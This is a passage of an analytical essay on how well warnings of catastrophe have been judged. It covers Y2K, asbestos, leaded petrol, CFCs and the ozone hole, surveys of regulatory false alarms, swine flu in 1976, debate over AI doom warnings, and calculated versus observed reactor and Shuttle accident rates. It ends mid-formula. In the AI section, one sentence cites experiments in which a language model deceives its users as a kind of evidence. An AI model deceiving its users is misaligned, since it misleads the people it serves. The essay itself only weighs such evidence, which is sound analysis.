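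Programs that organizations wrote for themselves would provide another test, since no supplier could have corrected them automatically. If suppliers' corrections protected the unprepared countries, in-house programs there should have failed much more often than purchased ones. If Quiggin is right, both kinds should have failed rarely or done little harm.

Engineers could also have run copies of unrepaired systems with the clocks set to 2000, counted the failures that would have stopped a service, and timed the repairs. An international food retailer tried something like this in one shop before 2000. Within five minutes the computers had shut down the tills, safes, security systems and temperature controls. Testing a random sample of systems could have shown how common such failures would have been, which a single test cannot do.

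Researchers will have another opportunity to study this kind of problem in January 2038. Many older systems based on Unix, a widely used operating system, store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and that count will then exceed the largest number they can store, 2,147,483,647. A study planned in advance could record who repaired what and keep unrepaired copies for testing.

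### Why nobody counted the benefits

No government fully studied the costs and benefits. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and according to Quiggin its official account was a self-congratulatory report of 17 pages. In the United States, the President's Council published about 30 pages, mostly on its own activities. Almost nobody in office had opposed the programme, so few people had a reason to investigate it.

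The costs of year 2000 work were also hard to separate from other spending. The Air Force study found that bases used the money for overdue maintenance, and one replaced generators dating from 1948. Much staff time went unrecorded. Nobody had defined how much checking was enough, and senior officers often demanded zero risk. One base checked whether a Toyota Land Cruiser would still work in the new year. Several technical managers thought the Air Force had spent far too much, but the study described the leadership's caution as reasonable given what leaders feared.

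Quiggin attributes such caution to the way organizations assign blame. Managers who recommended waiting would gain little if all went well and could lose their careers if something failed, while those who recommended checking everything were safe either way, because an uneventful new year would look like success. Lawsuits strengthened this incentive, especially in English-speaking countries. A jury could easily understand a two-digit date and would have little sympathy for a company that had known about the fault and ignored it.

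### Precaution where it suited those who paid

*A precautionary tale* (Phillimore and Davison, 2002) calls the response to the year 2000 problem an unexpected example of precaution, because the corporations and governments that championed the repairs routinely opposed precautionary policies on environmental problems such as global warming.

Quiggin's account of incentives helps explain the difference. A company that repaired its computers protected itself, by a fixed date, from failures its customers could sue over, and it often got better equipment as well. A company that cuts its carbon emissions pays the whole cost, while the benefits are spread across the world and over decades. The strength of the evidence cannot explain the difference, because climate scientists had built up decades of research, while almost no peer-reviewed work had assessed how serious the computer problem was. The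 amount organizations spend guarding against a danger is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

### Scoring the forecast

| Question | Forecast, 1998–1999 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Computer failures that disrupt business and public services | Hundreds of reported faults, mostly in bills, records and payments | Right about faults, wrong about serious disruption |
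| Mechanism | Misread years in software and chips, followed by cascades | Software misread years; chips rarely failed, and no large cascade occurred | Right for software only |
| Size | Mission-critical failures at 15 to 66% of companies, depending on the country | No serious national disruption; about 5% of British firms had any computer failure | Far too high |
| Timing | 35% of failures in 1999, 10% on 1 January and 55% later in 2000 | Minor faults before and around the new year, and few afterwards | Right about the date, wrong about the later peak |
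| Effect of action | Repairs would prevent most failures | Repairs removed real faults, but places that did less suffered little more | Some effect, of unknown size |

The forecast was partly self-defeating, because it prompted programmers to remove many real faults from tax, payroll and benefit systems in time. It was also partly a false alarm, because the danger from embedded chips was tiny even before anyone replaced the equipment.

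Testing a random sample of 300 chips could have exposed the error about chips much earlier. If 2% of chips had been faulty, the sample would have contained about six bad ones, and the chance of finding none would have been about 0.2%. At the true rate of about 0.001%, the sample would almost certainly have contained none. A fair sample would have been hard to draw because equipment varied so much, and testers would have had to check what each failure did, since many affected only the information shown to operators. But even several samples, one for each main type of equipment, would have cost very little compared with checking every refrigerator and sprinkler on an air base.

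## Surveys of many cases: ignored warnings, surprises and false alarms

Case histories can show how a forecast goes wrong, but researchers have to collect many cases to learn how often this happens. Their totals differ widely because they chose the cases in different ways.

### Known hazards, traced back to the first warning

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains 14 histories of hazards such as asbestos, radiation and overfishing. The agency asked specialists to find the first warning of each hazard, describe how people used or ignored it, and set out the costs. A second volume (2013) added old cases, such as leaded petrol, and unsettled ones, such as mobile phones.

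Most of the histories start from a known harm and work backward to the first warning. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner) reports that the first volume's editors also asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. The two volumes therefore cannot show what share of warnings prove right, but they are better evidence of how long governments take to act on a good warning.

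| Hazard | Early warning | First protective measures | Stronger measures | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1896 | 1921, British safety recommendations | 1934, international dose limit | 25 and 38 years |
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1931, British dust rules | 1999, British ban | 33 and 101 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | 1973, American limits | 1996, American ban for road vehicles | 48 and 71 years |
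| CFCs | 1974 | 1978, American ban in spray cans | 1987, international treaty | 4 and 13 years |

The asbestos warning came from Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, who reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. Gee and Greenberg describe what followed in *Asbestos*. In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people who had worked in one room. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but nobody checked the patient's claim. By 1918 American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. When British officials finally surveyed the workforce, they found scarred lungs in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. The 1931 rules applied only to manufacturing, and the authorities had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. According to *Too little too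 late*, an article on the rules, historians broadly agree that they came long after people understood the hazard.

Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear. By the time doctors had evidence of harm, factories had usually become less dusty, so officials could say the evidence concerned past conditions. Proving them wrong took another few decades. Murray himself told the 1906 inquiry that factories were said to be taking more care over dust.

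Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the next year. At a government conference in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the fuel would poison the public so gradually that nearly every car would be using it before people noticed. Manufacturers suspended sales while a committee investigated, then resumed them in 1926 after the committee found no good grounds for a ban. Henderson was right about the kind of harm, the mechanism and the slow timing.

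Henderson's warning to the public was a forecast, but Deane and the doctors who reported X-ray injuries in 1896 were describing people who had already been harmed. Many of the agency's "early warnings" are therefore reports of existing harm. They show how badly governments can respond to evidence, but we can learn less from them about how well anyone can predict a danger before it appears. A planner who wants to avoid another disaster like asbestos should fund people to collect and follow up such reports. Deane wrote in 1898 that only reliable death statistics would give convincing proof, and that inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to gather them.

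### A surprise behind an ignored warning

The agency's preface describes asbestos as a hazard that took people "by surprise", although it also dates the first credible warning to 1898. Both are defensible, because asbestos causes several diseases. Deane's 1898 warning was about lung damage. Doctors began to report lung cancer in asbestos workers in the 1930s, and in 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a rare cancer. Of 47 patients with mesothelioma, 45 had been exposed to asbestos, including some who had played on waste dumps as children. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the cancer, which took about 40 years to appear, and nobody seems to have predicted this in 1898.

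Mesothelioma was therefore a surprise, but stricter dust control against the lung disease would have prevented many of the cancers too. Better ventilation protects against any disease caused by breathing dust, including those doctors have not yet described. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch asbestos ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected by 2030.

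### CFCs and the hole nobody forecast

Thomas Midgley, the American engineer who had introduced leaded petrol, helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 to replace the toxic or flammable gases then used in refrigerators. In one demonstration he breathed in CFC gas and blew out a candle with it, which showed that it was neither poisonous nor flammable, the dangers people had in mind. CFCs were also so stable that they stayed in the air for decades, but for more than 40 years nobody worked out where they would end up. As late as 1973 the chemist James Lovelock, who had measured CFCs over the Atlantic, saw no conceivable hazard in them.

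In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, described one:

1. CFCs do not dissolve in rain or react with other gases near the ground, so they slowly drift up into the stratosphere.
2. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO).
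4. The chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own, which frees the chlorine to attack again. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

Ozone blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss from CFCs, so this was a genuine forecast, and governments acted on it unusually quickly. The University of Leicester's chronology *Ozone and CFC's* records that the United States banned CFCs as spray-can propellants in 1978 and that the European Community agreed on voluntary production limits in 1979. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) calls the response immediate. But manufacturers continued to use CFCs in refrigerators and foams.

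The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the world's ozone, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4%. In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had already fallen by about 40%. A NASA satellite had recorded similar values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

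The models had left out the reactions responsible for the Antarctic ozone loss. They included reactions between gases, which leave most of the chlorine in two compounds that do not attack ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. In the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form. The two compounds react on the surface of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine molecules into atoms, which destroy ozone within weeks. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the cloud reactions in 1986, and research flights in 1987 found the high levels of chlorine monoxide that the explanation required.

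Molina and Rowland correctly predicted that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer. But their mechanism was incomplete, and forecasts based on it put the loss over Antarctica far too low and too late. Baldwin and the Y2K forecasters overestimated the harm. A government that had waited for the ozone models to agree would have seen them converge on a small loss just before the hole appeared. Cutting CFCs because of the 1974 forecast also reduced the damage that the models had missed. It slowed global warming too, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, as a scientist warned in 1975.

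Governments agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover fully around the middle of the century or later. The University of Bristol's *The last ozone-layer damaging chemicals to be phased out are finally falling* reports that atmospheric levels of the milder chemicals that replaced CFCs peaked in 2021, several years earlier than forecast in 2022. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement" and thought nobody had been harmed. The European Environment Agency, in its preface, expected thousands of extra skin cancers over 50 years.

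### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution argue that acting on early evidence leads governments to regulate dangers that do not exist. Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases in a 2013 chapter of the agency's second volume. The chapter builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

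A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if a government had acted, for example with a ban or a warning label, and there was at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

To find candidates, they searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This produced 88 alleged cases. For each, they first consulted reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then reviews by national agencies, and finally journal articles. Their list divides as follows:

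| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm without government action | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Another hazard remained | 7 | Hair dyes, which critics cleared of only some cancers |
| Precaution would create a new risk | 6 | Nitrites, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism in cured meat |
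| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The critics' lists of false alarms are a poor guide to which warnings failed, because they included the destruction of the ozone layer, global warming and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, all of which are real.

Of the four confirmed cases, only two concerned a technology. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism was specific to rats. American regulators also approved no new uses of food irradiation for about 20 years, although it proved safe for consumers. The other two cases concerned natural diseases. In 1971 the government had farmers plant extra maize to make up for expected losses from a blight, which returned but did much less damage than expected. In 1976 it tried to vaccinate the whole country against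 swine flu.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The virus resembled that of the 1918–1919 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. Before 1976, every new strain scientists had identified had caused a major epidemic, and two theories about the timing of epidemics suggested that another was due.

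David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating everyone before the next winter. One of his advisers preferred to make the vaccine and store it until the virus reappeared. Sencer thought this would leave too little time to vaccinate people. In the 1957 pandemic, doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began. President Ford consulted experts at a meeting, and they voted unanimously to go ahead. He then asked Congress for $135 million.

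On cost alone, the decision was reasonable. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, a $135 million programme would pay for itself as long as the chance of a similar pandemic exceeded about 7%. But the programme continued even after there was evidence that the strain was mild. British researchers infected six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, and an American study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild.

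Doctors vaccinated about 40 million people. In December the government suspended the programme because some vaccinated people were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease that attacks the nerves. It was appearing in one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million among everyone else. At that rate the vaccinations would have led to 200 to 400 cases. The virus did not return that winter. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

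Hansen and Tickner think that even in hindsight the decision was not obviously wrong, though they fault officials for shutting out dissent. That seems fair for the decision to manufacture the vaccine, but injecting it into 40 million people when the virus had not reappeared is harder to defend, because officials could have stored the doses and decided later. The programme also left a national disease surveillance system, which helps against outbreaks that nobody has predicted.

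### Recounting the 88 cases

The figure of four depends heavily on the definition of a false positive. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, so the alarm was false in the ordinary sense. But health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the alarm was not a *regulatory* false positive. The same rule excludes the alarm about coffee and pancreatic cancer. The table counts the 88 cases again under looser definitions, each of which adds cases to the one above it.

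| Cases counted as false alarms | False alarms | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four regulatory false positives | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| The same four, ignoring unresolved cases | 4 | 56 | 7% |
| Plus alarms that led to no regulation | At most 14 | 56 | 25% |
| Plus alarms where another hazard remained | At most 21 | 56 | 38% |
| Plus every unresolved case | At most 53 | 88 | 60% |

The third row adds ten of the 11 unregulated alarms, leaving out the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections. The fourth row suits anyone who scores forecasts by the kind of harm, because a forecast that a hair dye causes one cancer is wrong even if the dye causes another. The last row assumes that every open question will be settled in favour of safety, which is very unlikely. The list is therefore compatible with almost any share of false alarms from 5% to 60%.

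The standard of proof was also uneven. The researchers counted a case as a false positive only if they were highly confident that there was no harm, but as a real risk if there was a hazard and people were exposed to it. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that they had labelled some risks "real" without any demonstrated harm. For example, they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and statistical associations as proven causes.

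Most of the cases came from a few writers, several of whom wanted to show that governments over-regulate. Hansen and Tickner, who judged the cases, defend precaution, so they also had a stake in the result. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published the whole list so that others could check it.

They conclude that fear of false positives should not stop governments from taking justified precautions. The low count of false positives is weak support for this because, as they note, agencies usually demand strong evidence before regulating. A survey of past rules cannot show how many needless rules a government would make if it acted on weaker evidence.

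### Alarms chosen before anyone knew the outcome

A better sample would consist of warnings listed before it was clear which were true. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came close to this. He took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had described in a 1977 book, and judged about 30 years later whether the warnings were valid. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in Resources, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 (42%) were false alarms. If the 31 were a random sample of such controversies, the true share of false alarms would probably be between 26% and 59%.

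Mazur's verdicts are also open to dispute. In 1959 Americans stopped buying cranberries because of a weedkiller suspected of causing cancer. Mazur calls this a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner call it unresolved. Mazur's sample also covers only alarms that became public controversies, so it misses warnings like Deane's.

Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was valid. Warnings that began as ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution proved true more often than those from government officials or citizens' groups. So did warnings that appeared on their own rather than amid a run of other scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. These are tendencies in 31 cases, and Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT is a prominent exception, because she wrote as a journalist and a citizen.

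### The argument from failed forecasts of doom

Some writers argue that warnings of an AI catastrophe deserve little credence because earlier forecasts of doom failed. Bailey gives a short version and Palladium a longer one. James Lewis makes the bluntest statement in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by an American think tank, where he calls AI "the latest in a series of panics". Put together, the argument runs:

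1. For about a century, prominent people have forecast that technology or economic growth would cause a vast catastrophe.
2. These catastrophes did not happen.
3. They failed to happen because the forecasters reasoned badly, and not through luck or prevention.
4. People who warn of AI catastrophe reason in the same way.
5. Their warnings therefore deserve little credence.

For the first two premises, Bailey cites Ehrlich's predictions of famine, a 1970 forecast that 75% of animal species would be extinct before 2000, and a geologist's warning in 2002 that oil production would peak around 2022 and bring war and starvation. Palladium makes the most detailed case for the third and fourth. It describes forecasters who show that a catastrophe is possible in principle and then conclude, without good grounds, that it will happen soon. In its account, popular writers drop the remaining caveats, and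 the public loses interest after 20 or 30 years. But Palladium accepts that each forecast should be judged on its merits, which makes its conclusion weaker than Lewis's.

### Lists of failures that were not all failures

The writer Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. A hand-picked example of a groundless worry means little, he argues, because everybody already knew that there had been at least one. An argument from past false alarms would need an unbiased survey showing that people worry needlessly more often than they ignore real dangers. Alexander applies the same standard to people who warn about AI. They like to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, but one mistaken denial does not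 show that superintelligent AI is possible.

Mazur's 31 cases are the closest thing to the survey that Alexander asks for, and most of those warnings were valid. A defender of the argument can correctly answer that they concerned pesticides and drugs, and that no forecast of the end of civilization has yet come true. But survivors could not have observed anything else. Gee and Greenberg describe a similar mistake among asbestos workers, who pointed to the healthy old colleagues at the annual pensioners' party as proof that the dust was safe, although those who had died could not be there. As shown earlier, humanity's survival so far is strong evidence against a high yearly risk of extinction but weak evidence against a low one.

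Some entries on the lists of failures also don't belong there. Lewis includes a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and contrasts this with 7 million deaths from Covid-19, a figure that counts only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit was right about the kind of harm and the timing, and perhaps overestimated its size by a factor of two. Lewis also says that all the panics proved wrong, yet he accepts that nuclear war was a real threat to humanity's existence.

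The third premise also fails for CFCs and acid rain, which even Palladium counts as problems that people solved. The warnings about them are evidence for taking precautions. Ehrlich's predictions of famine are better evidence for the argument, because his reasoning about food production was mistaken.

Even if every past forecast of global catastrophe had failed, that would justify only a moderate reduction in the probability given to the next one. Suppose a planner thinks it equally likely that 10% of such forecasts are true or that 1% are, which gives an average of 5.5%. If ten forecasts then fail, the planner should lower the probability of the 10% rate from 50% to about 28%, because the chance of ten failures is 35% at that rate and 90% at the 1% rate. The chance that the next forecast is true falls substantially, from 5.5% to 3.5%, but a 3.5% chance of global catastrophe would still justify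 large precautions.

### Who gave the warning, and how exactly

Warnings about technology vary widely, but the fourth premise treats AI warnings as typical of them. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists examined the claim and agreed that there was no danger. Victorian doctors feared a smaller harm, that the motion of trains could drive passengers insane. Many leading researchers share the concern about AI, and there is no comparable consensus that the technology is safe.

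Expertise helps less when a forecast goes beyond the expert's field. Ehrlich knew about animal populations, and the geologist knew about oil wells. They went wrong mainly in predicting how farmers, markets and governments would respond. AI researchers could make the same mistake, since they can know how a model works without knowing how institutions will react to it. Mazur's findings are awkward for both sides of the AI debate, because warnings from laboratory results proved right more often than those from citizens' campaigns. An open letter calling for a pause in AI development, like the March 2023 letter that Bailey criticizes, is more like a citizens' campaign. A published experiment in which a model deceives its users is closer to a laboratory result.

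Ehrlich named a decade and was wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction by AI, declines to give dates, so he cannot be refuted, but he also cannot be credited with accuracy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so critics cannot fairly count that forecast as a failure before 2043.

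In judging a forecast, a date matters less than a mechanism whose parts people can check. Molina and Rowland gave no reliable date for serious ozone loss, but chemists could measure each reaction in the laboratory and look for CFCs in the stratosphere. Drexler gave detailed arithmetic for grey goo, but nobody could test a machine that did not exist. The record of failed predictions of doom therefore counts most heavily against AI forecasts that go straight from a capable system to human extinction by a stated year, and much less against claims that researchers can test directly, such as "this model can help a beginner make a toxin".

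Bailey concludes from the failures that AI companies should learn by trial and error instead of attempting perfect foresight. Trial and error works when mistakes show up quickly and people can undo them. Officials knew within a year that swine flu had not returned, but mesothelioma took about 40 years to appear after asbestos exposure, and CFCs released in the 1970s are still in the air.

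## Calculated accident risks compared with accident records

Some accidents are too harmful to learn about by trial and error, so engineers calculate their probability in advance. Nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle have since had enough accidents to check the calculations.

### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers estimate the chance of a rare accident by breaking it into smaller failures whose frequency they know. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used two kinds of diagram for this. An event tree starts with an initial failure and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces it back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

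Suppose a reactor loses its outside electricity once every ten years and must then run its cooling pumps on backup power. Backup power fails if both diesel generators fail or if their shared fuel tank is empty. Each generator fails 2% of the time, so both fail 0.04% of the time if the failures are independent. The tank is empty 0.01% of the time. Adding these in a fault tree gives a 0.05% chance of losing backup power. The staff then have a 90% chance of restoring electricity before the fuel melts. Multiplying along the event tree gives the rate of meltdowns:

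0.1 per year × 0.0005 × 0.1 = 0.000005 per year, or one in 200,000 years.

Engineers repeat this for every other branch and add the results. Suppose they omit a branch in which a flood cuts the power lines and disables both generators, causing the core to melt, and that this happens once in 10,000 years. The true rate of core melts is then about one in 9,500 years, 21 times the calculated rate.

Errors in the branches that engineers include can make the calculated risk too high or too low. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) report in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* that early reactor studies overestimated how often initial failures occur. A missing branch, however, can only make the total too low, because no branch has a negative probability. People are poor at noticing missing branches, as experiments in the next section show.

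The flood also makes the generators fail together, while the calculation assumed that they fail independently. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, which had 13 backup generators. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of 12 failing in the same year would be about one in 100 billion. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of them at once.

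### The Rasmussen report

Early estimates of reactor risk were little more than guesses. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance of a major accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that the Commission admitted nobody would ever know the exact figure. In 1966 the manufacturer General Electric also arrived at one in a million, by assuming that three major systems would each fail once in 100 years and multiplying the three probabilities.

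The 1975 study, usually called the Rasmussen report after its director, Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was far more thorough. Sixty people worked on it over three years. They put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. They thought the probabilities in their graphs of deaths and damage from accidents might be wrong by a factor of five either way. The same factor would put the chance of a core melt between one in 100,000 and one in 4,000 per reactor-year. They also calculated that an accident killing 1,000 people at any of 100 American reactors was as unlikely as a meteorite killing 1,000 Americans.

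Rasmussen's team acknowledged that there was "no way of proving" that they had considered every accident, but thought they were unlikely to have missed an important one. They reasoned that a large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt, and that physicists know what makes fuel melt. This reasoning can produce a complete list of physical routes to a meltdown but still miss some of the events that cause them. The team's list included loss of cooling, which melted the fuel at Fukushima. But Siu and colleagues point out that the team's core-melt figure did not include estimates for earthquakes, fires and floods.

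In the late 1970s, a review committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then announced that it did not consider the overall risk estimates reliable. Some engineers still defended the estimates. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, compared the study's core-melt figure with experience from commercial and US Navy reactors and concluded that the figure could not be too low.

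### Meltdowns per reactor-year

By the end of 2012, commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counts eight cases in which a significant amount of fuel melted: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), one each at Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in Ukraine (1986) and Greifswald in East Germany (1989), and three at Fukushima.

The table compares calculated and observed accident rates. Some of these rates are for core damage, which is slightly less severe than a core melt, but many studies treat the two as nearly the same.

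| Estimate | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Rasmussen report, 1975 | 1 in 20,000 |
| American plants, calculated in the 1990s | About 1 in 10,000 |
| American plants, calculated mostly since 2008 | 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000, average 1 in 20,000 |
| New designs, calculated | 1 in 25 million to 1 in 500,000 |
| World record to 2012, eight accidents | 1 in 1,906 |
| World record to 2012, counting Fukushima once | 1 in 2,541 |
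| American record, one accident | 1 in 3,840 |

The expected number of meltdowns worldwide by 2012 was 0.8 at Rasmussen's rate and 3.8 at one in 4,000, the pessimistic end of the range. Even at the pessimistic rate, the chance of six or more was only about 19%. The world record therefore fits only the pessimistic end. But Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors, and the reactors at Chernobyl and Saint-Laurent had quite different designs. The American record is a fairer test, but it contains only one accident, Three Mile Island. At Rasmussen's rate, there was about a 17% chance of at least one accident in that time, so Three Mile Island alone does not refute the estimate.

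The observed rate also depends on which accidents people count. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts only three to five, because it leaves out Saint-Laurent and Greifswald. Estimates compiled by Siu and colleagues range from one in 10,000 reactor-years to one in 500. The industry has now passed 20,000 reactor-years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*. If no more cores have melted since Raju's count, that count gives a rate of about one in 2,500 reactor-years.

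The average calculated accident rate for American plants is now the same as in 1975, largely by coincidence. Later studies raised the total by adding fires, earthquakes and floods, while plant owners lowered it by fixing weaknesses that the studies had exposed. Finding those weaknesses may be the most useful result of a fault tree, and a fault tree can reveal them even if its total is wrong.

### Can a new reactor be a thousand times safer?

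The French company Areva calculated that its newest reactor design would have about one core-damage accident per 1.4 million reactor-years. Raju tests such figures against the worldwide accident record. He starts by treating all accident rates as equally likely, then weights each rate λ by how probable the *n* accidents observed in *T* reactor-years would be at that rate, which is proportional to (λ*T*)^*n* × e^(−λ*T*). The probability that the true rate is as low as Areva's figure is about 5 in 10^24. It rises only to about 3 in 10^16 if he allows for safety having improved up to fiftyfold.

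These tiny probabilities overstate the case against the calculated risks. Areva's figure is about 740 times lower than the observed average, so a model that caps improvement at a factor of 50 almost rules it out in advance. Siu and colleagues, writing for the American regulator, object more generally to pooling all reactors, because calculated risks differ more than tenfold among American plants alone and owners made many changes after Three Mile Island. They concede that a large gap between calculations and the world record should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

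Raju shows that past reactors were much less safe than manufacturers say their new ones are. He can't show that the new ones are equally unsafe, but the manufacturers can't demonstrate their claim from experience either. Establishing an accident rate below one in 1.4 million reactor-years with 95% confidence would take about 4.2 million reactor-years without an accident, or more than 10,000 years for a fleet of 400 reactors. In a study of American plants published in 1990, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised caution about any calculated rate below one in 100,000, because analysts might not have considered every event. The calculated rates for all the new designs in the table are below that level.

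### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman later compared estimates from within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly one in 100 per flight. Managers put it at one in 100,000, which would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

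NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. That is one loss in about 68 flights. The chance of two or more losses was 39% if the engineers were right and about one in a million if the managers were.

Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. NASA later used its latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience to estimate the risk at each stage of the program, as described in *Shuttle Risk Progression*. It put the chance of disaster at one in 9 on each of the first nine flights and one in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was the Challenger disaster, according to a news report on collectSPACE. At those odds, the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely was about 7%, so either NASA was lucky or the later estimate is somewhat too high. Either way, 24 successes could not support the managers' figure, because a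 shuttle with a one in 100 chance of disaster would complete 24 flights safely 79% of the time.

### Two calculations about bombs

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Teller and two others set out the argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first test. They found that, even with generous assumptions about fusion, the burning air would lose more heat as radiation than fusion would produce at any temperature, so the reaction would die out. Governments have since exploded hundreds of bombs in the atmosphere without igniting it.

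The United States tested Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb, in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but it produced 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over about 18,000 square kilometres and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction of lithium-7. Only 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The rest was lithium-7, which fast neutrons can split to make tritium, a fuel for fusion. Physicists had barely studied this reaction before the test, and their estimate of how readily it occurs rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954.

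But *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) rejects this explanation. Modern computer models at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, show that lithium-7 added little to the explosion. The rival laboratory at Livermore got similar results from its own models. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers had poor data on how materials behave under extreme pressure, but think the real reason for the error may never be known. Experts can therefore make a serious miscalculation and misidentify its cause for decades.

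The two calculations also had different aims. Teller's group needed only to show that fusion could not keep up with the heat losses, so they could choose assumptions that exaggerated the danger and still reach a reassuring answer. The Bravo designers wanted to estimate the most likely size of the explosion, and such an estimate has no built-in margin for error.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

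Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute used Castle Bravo, with the lithium-7 explanation, as an example of how a serious calculation can fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated probability of disaster applies only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The catastrophe must happen either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so:

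P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability of two things both being true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore:

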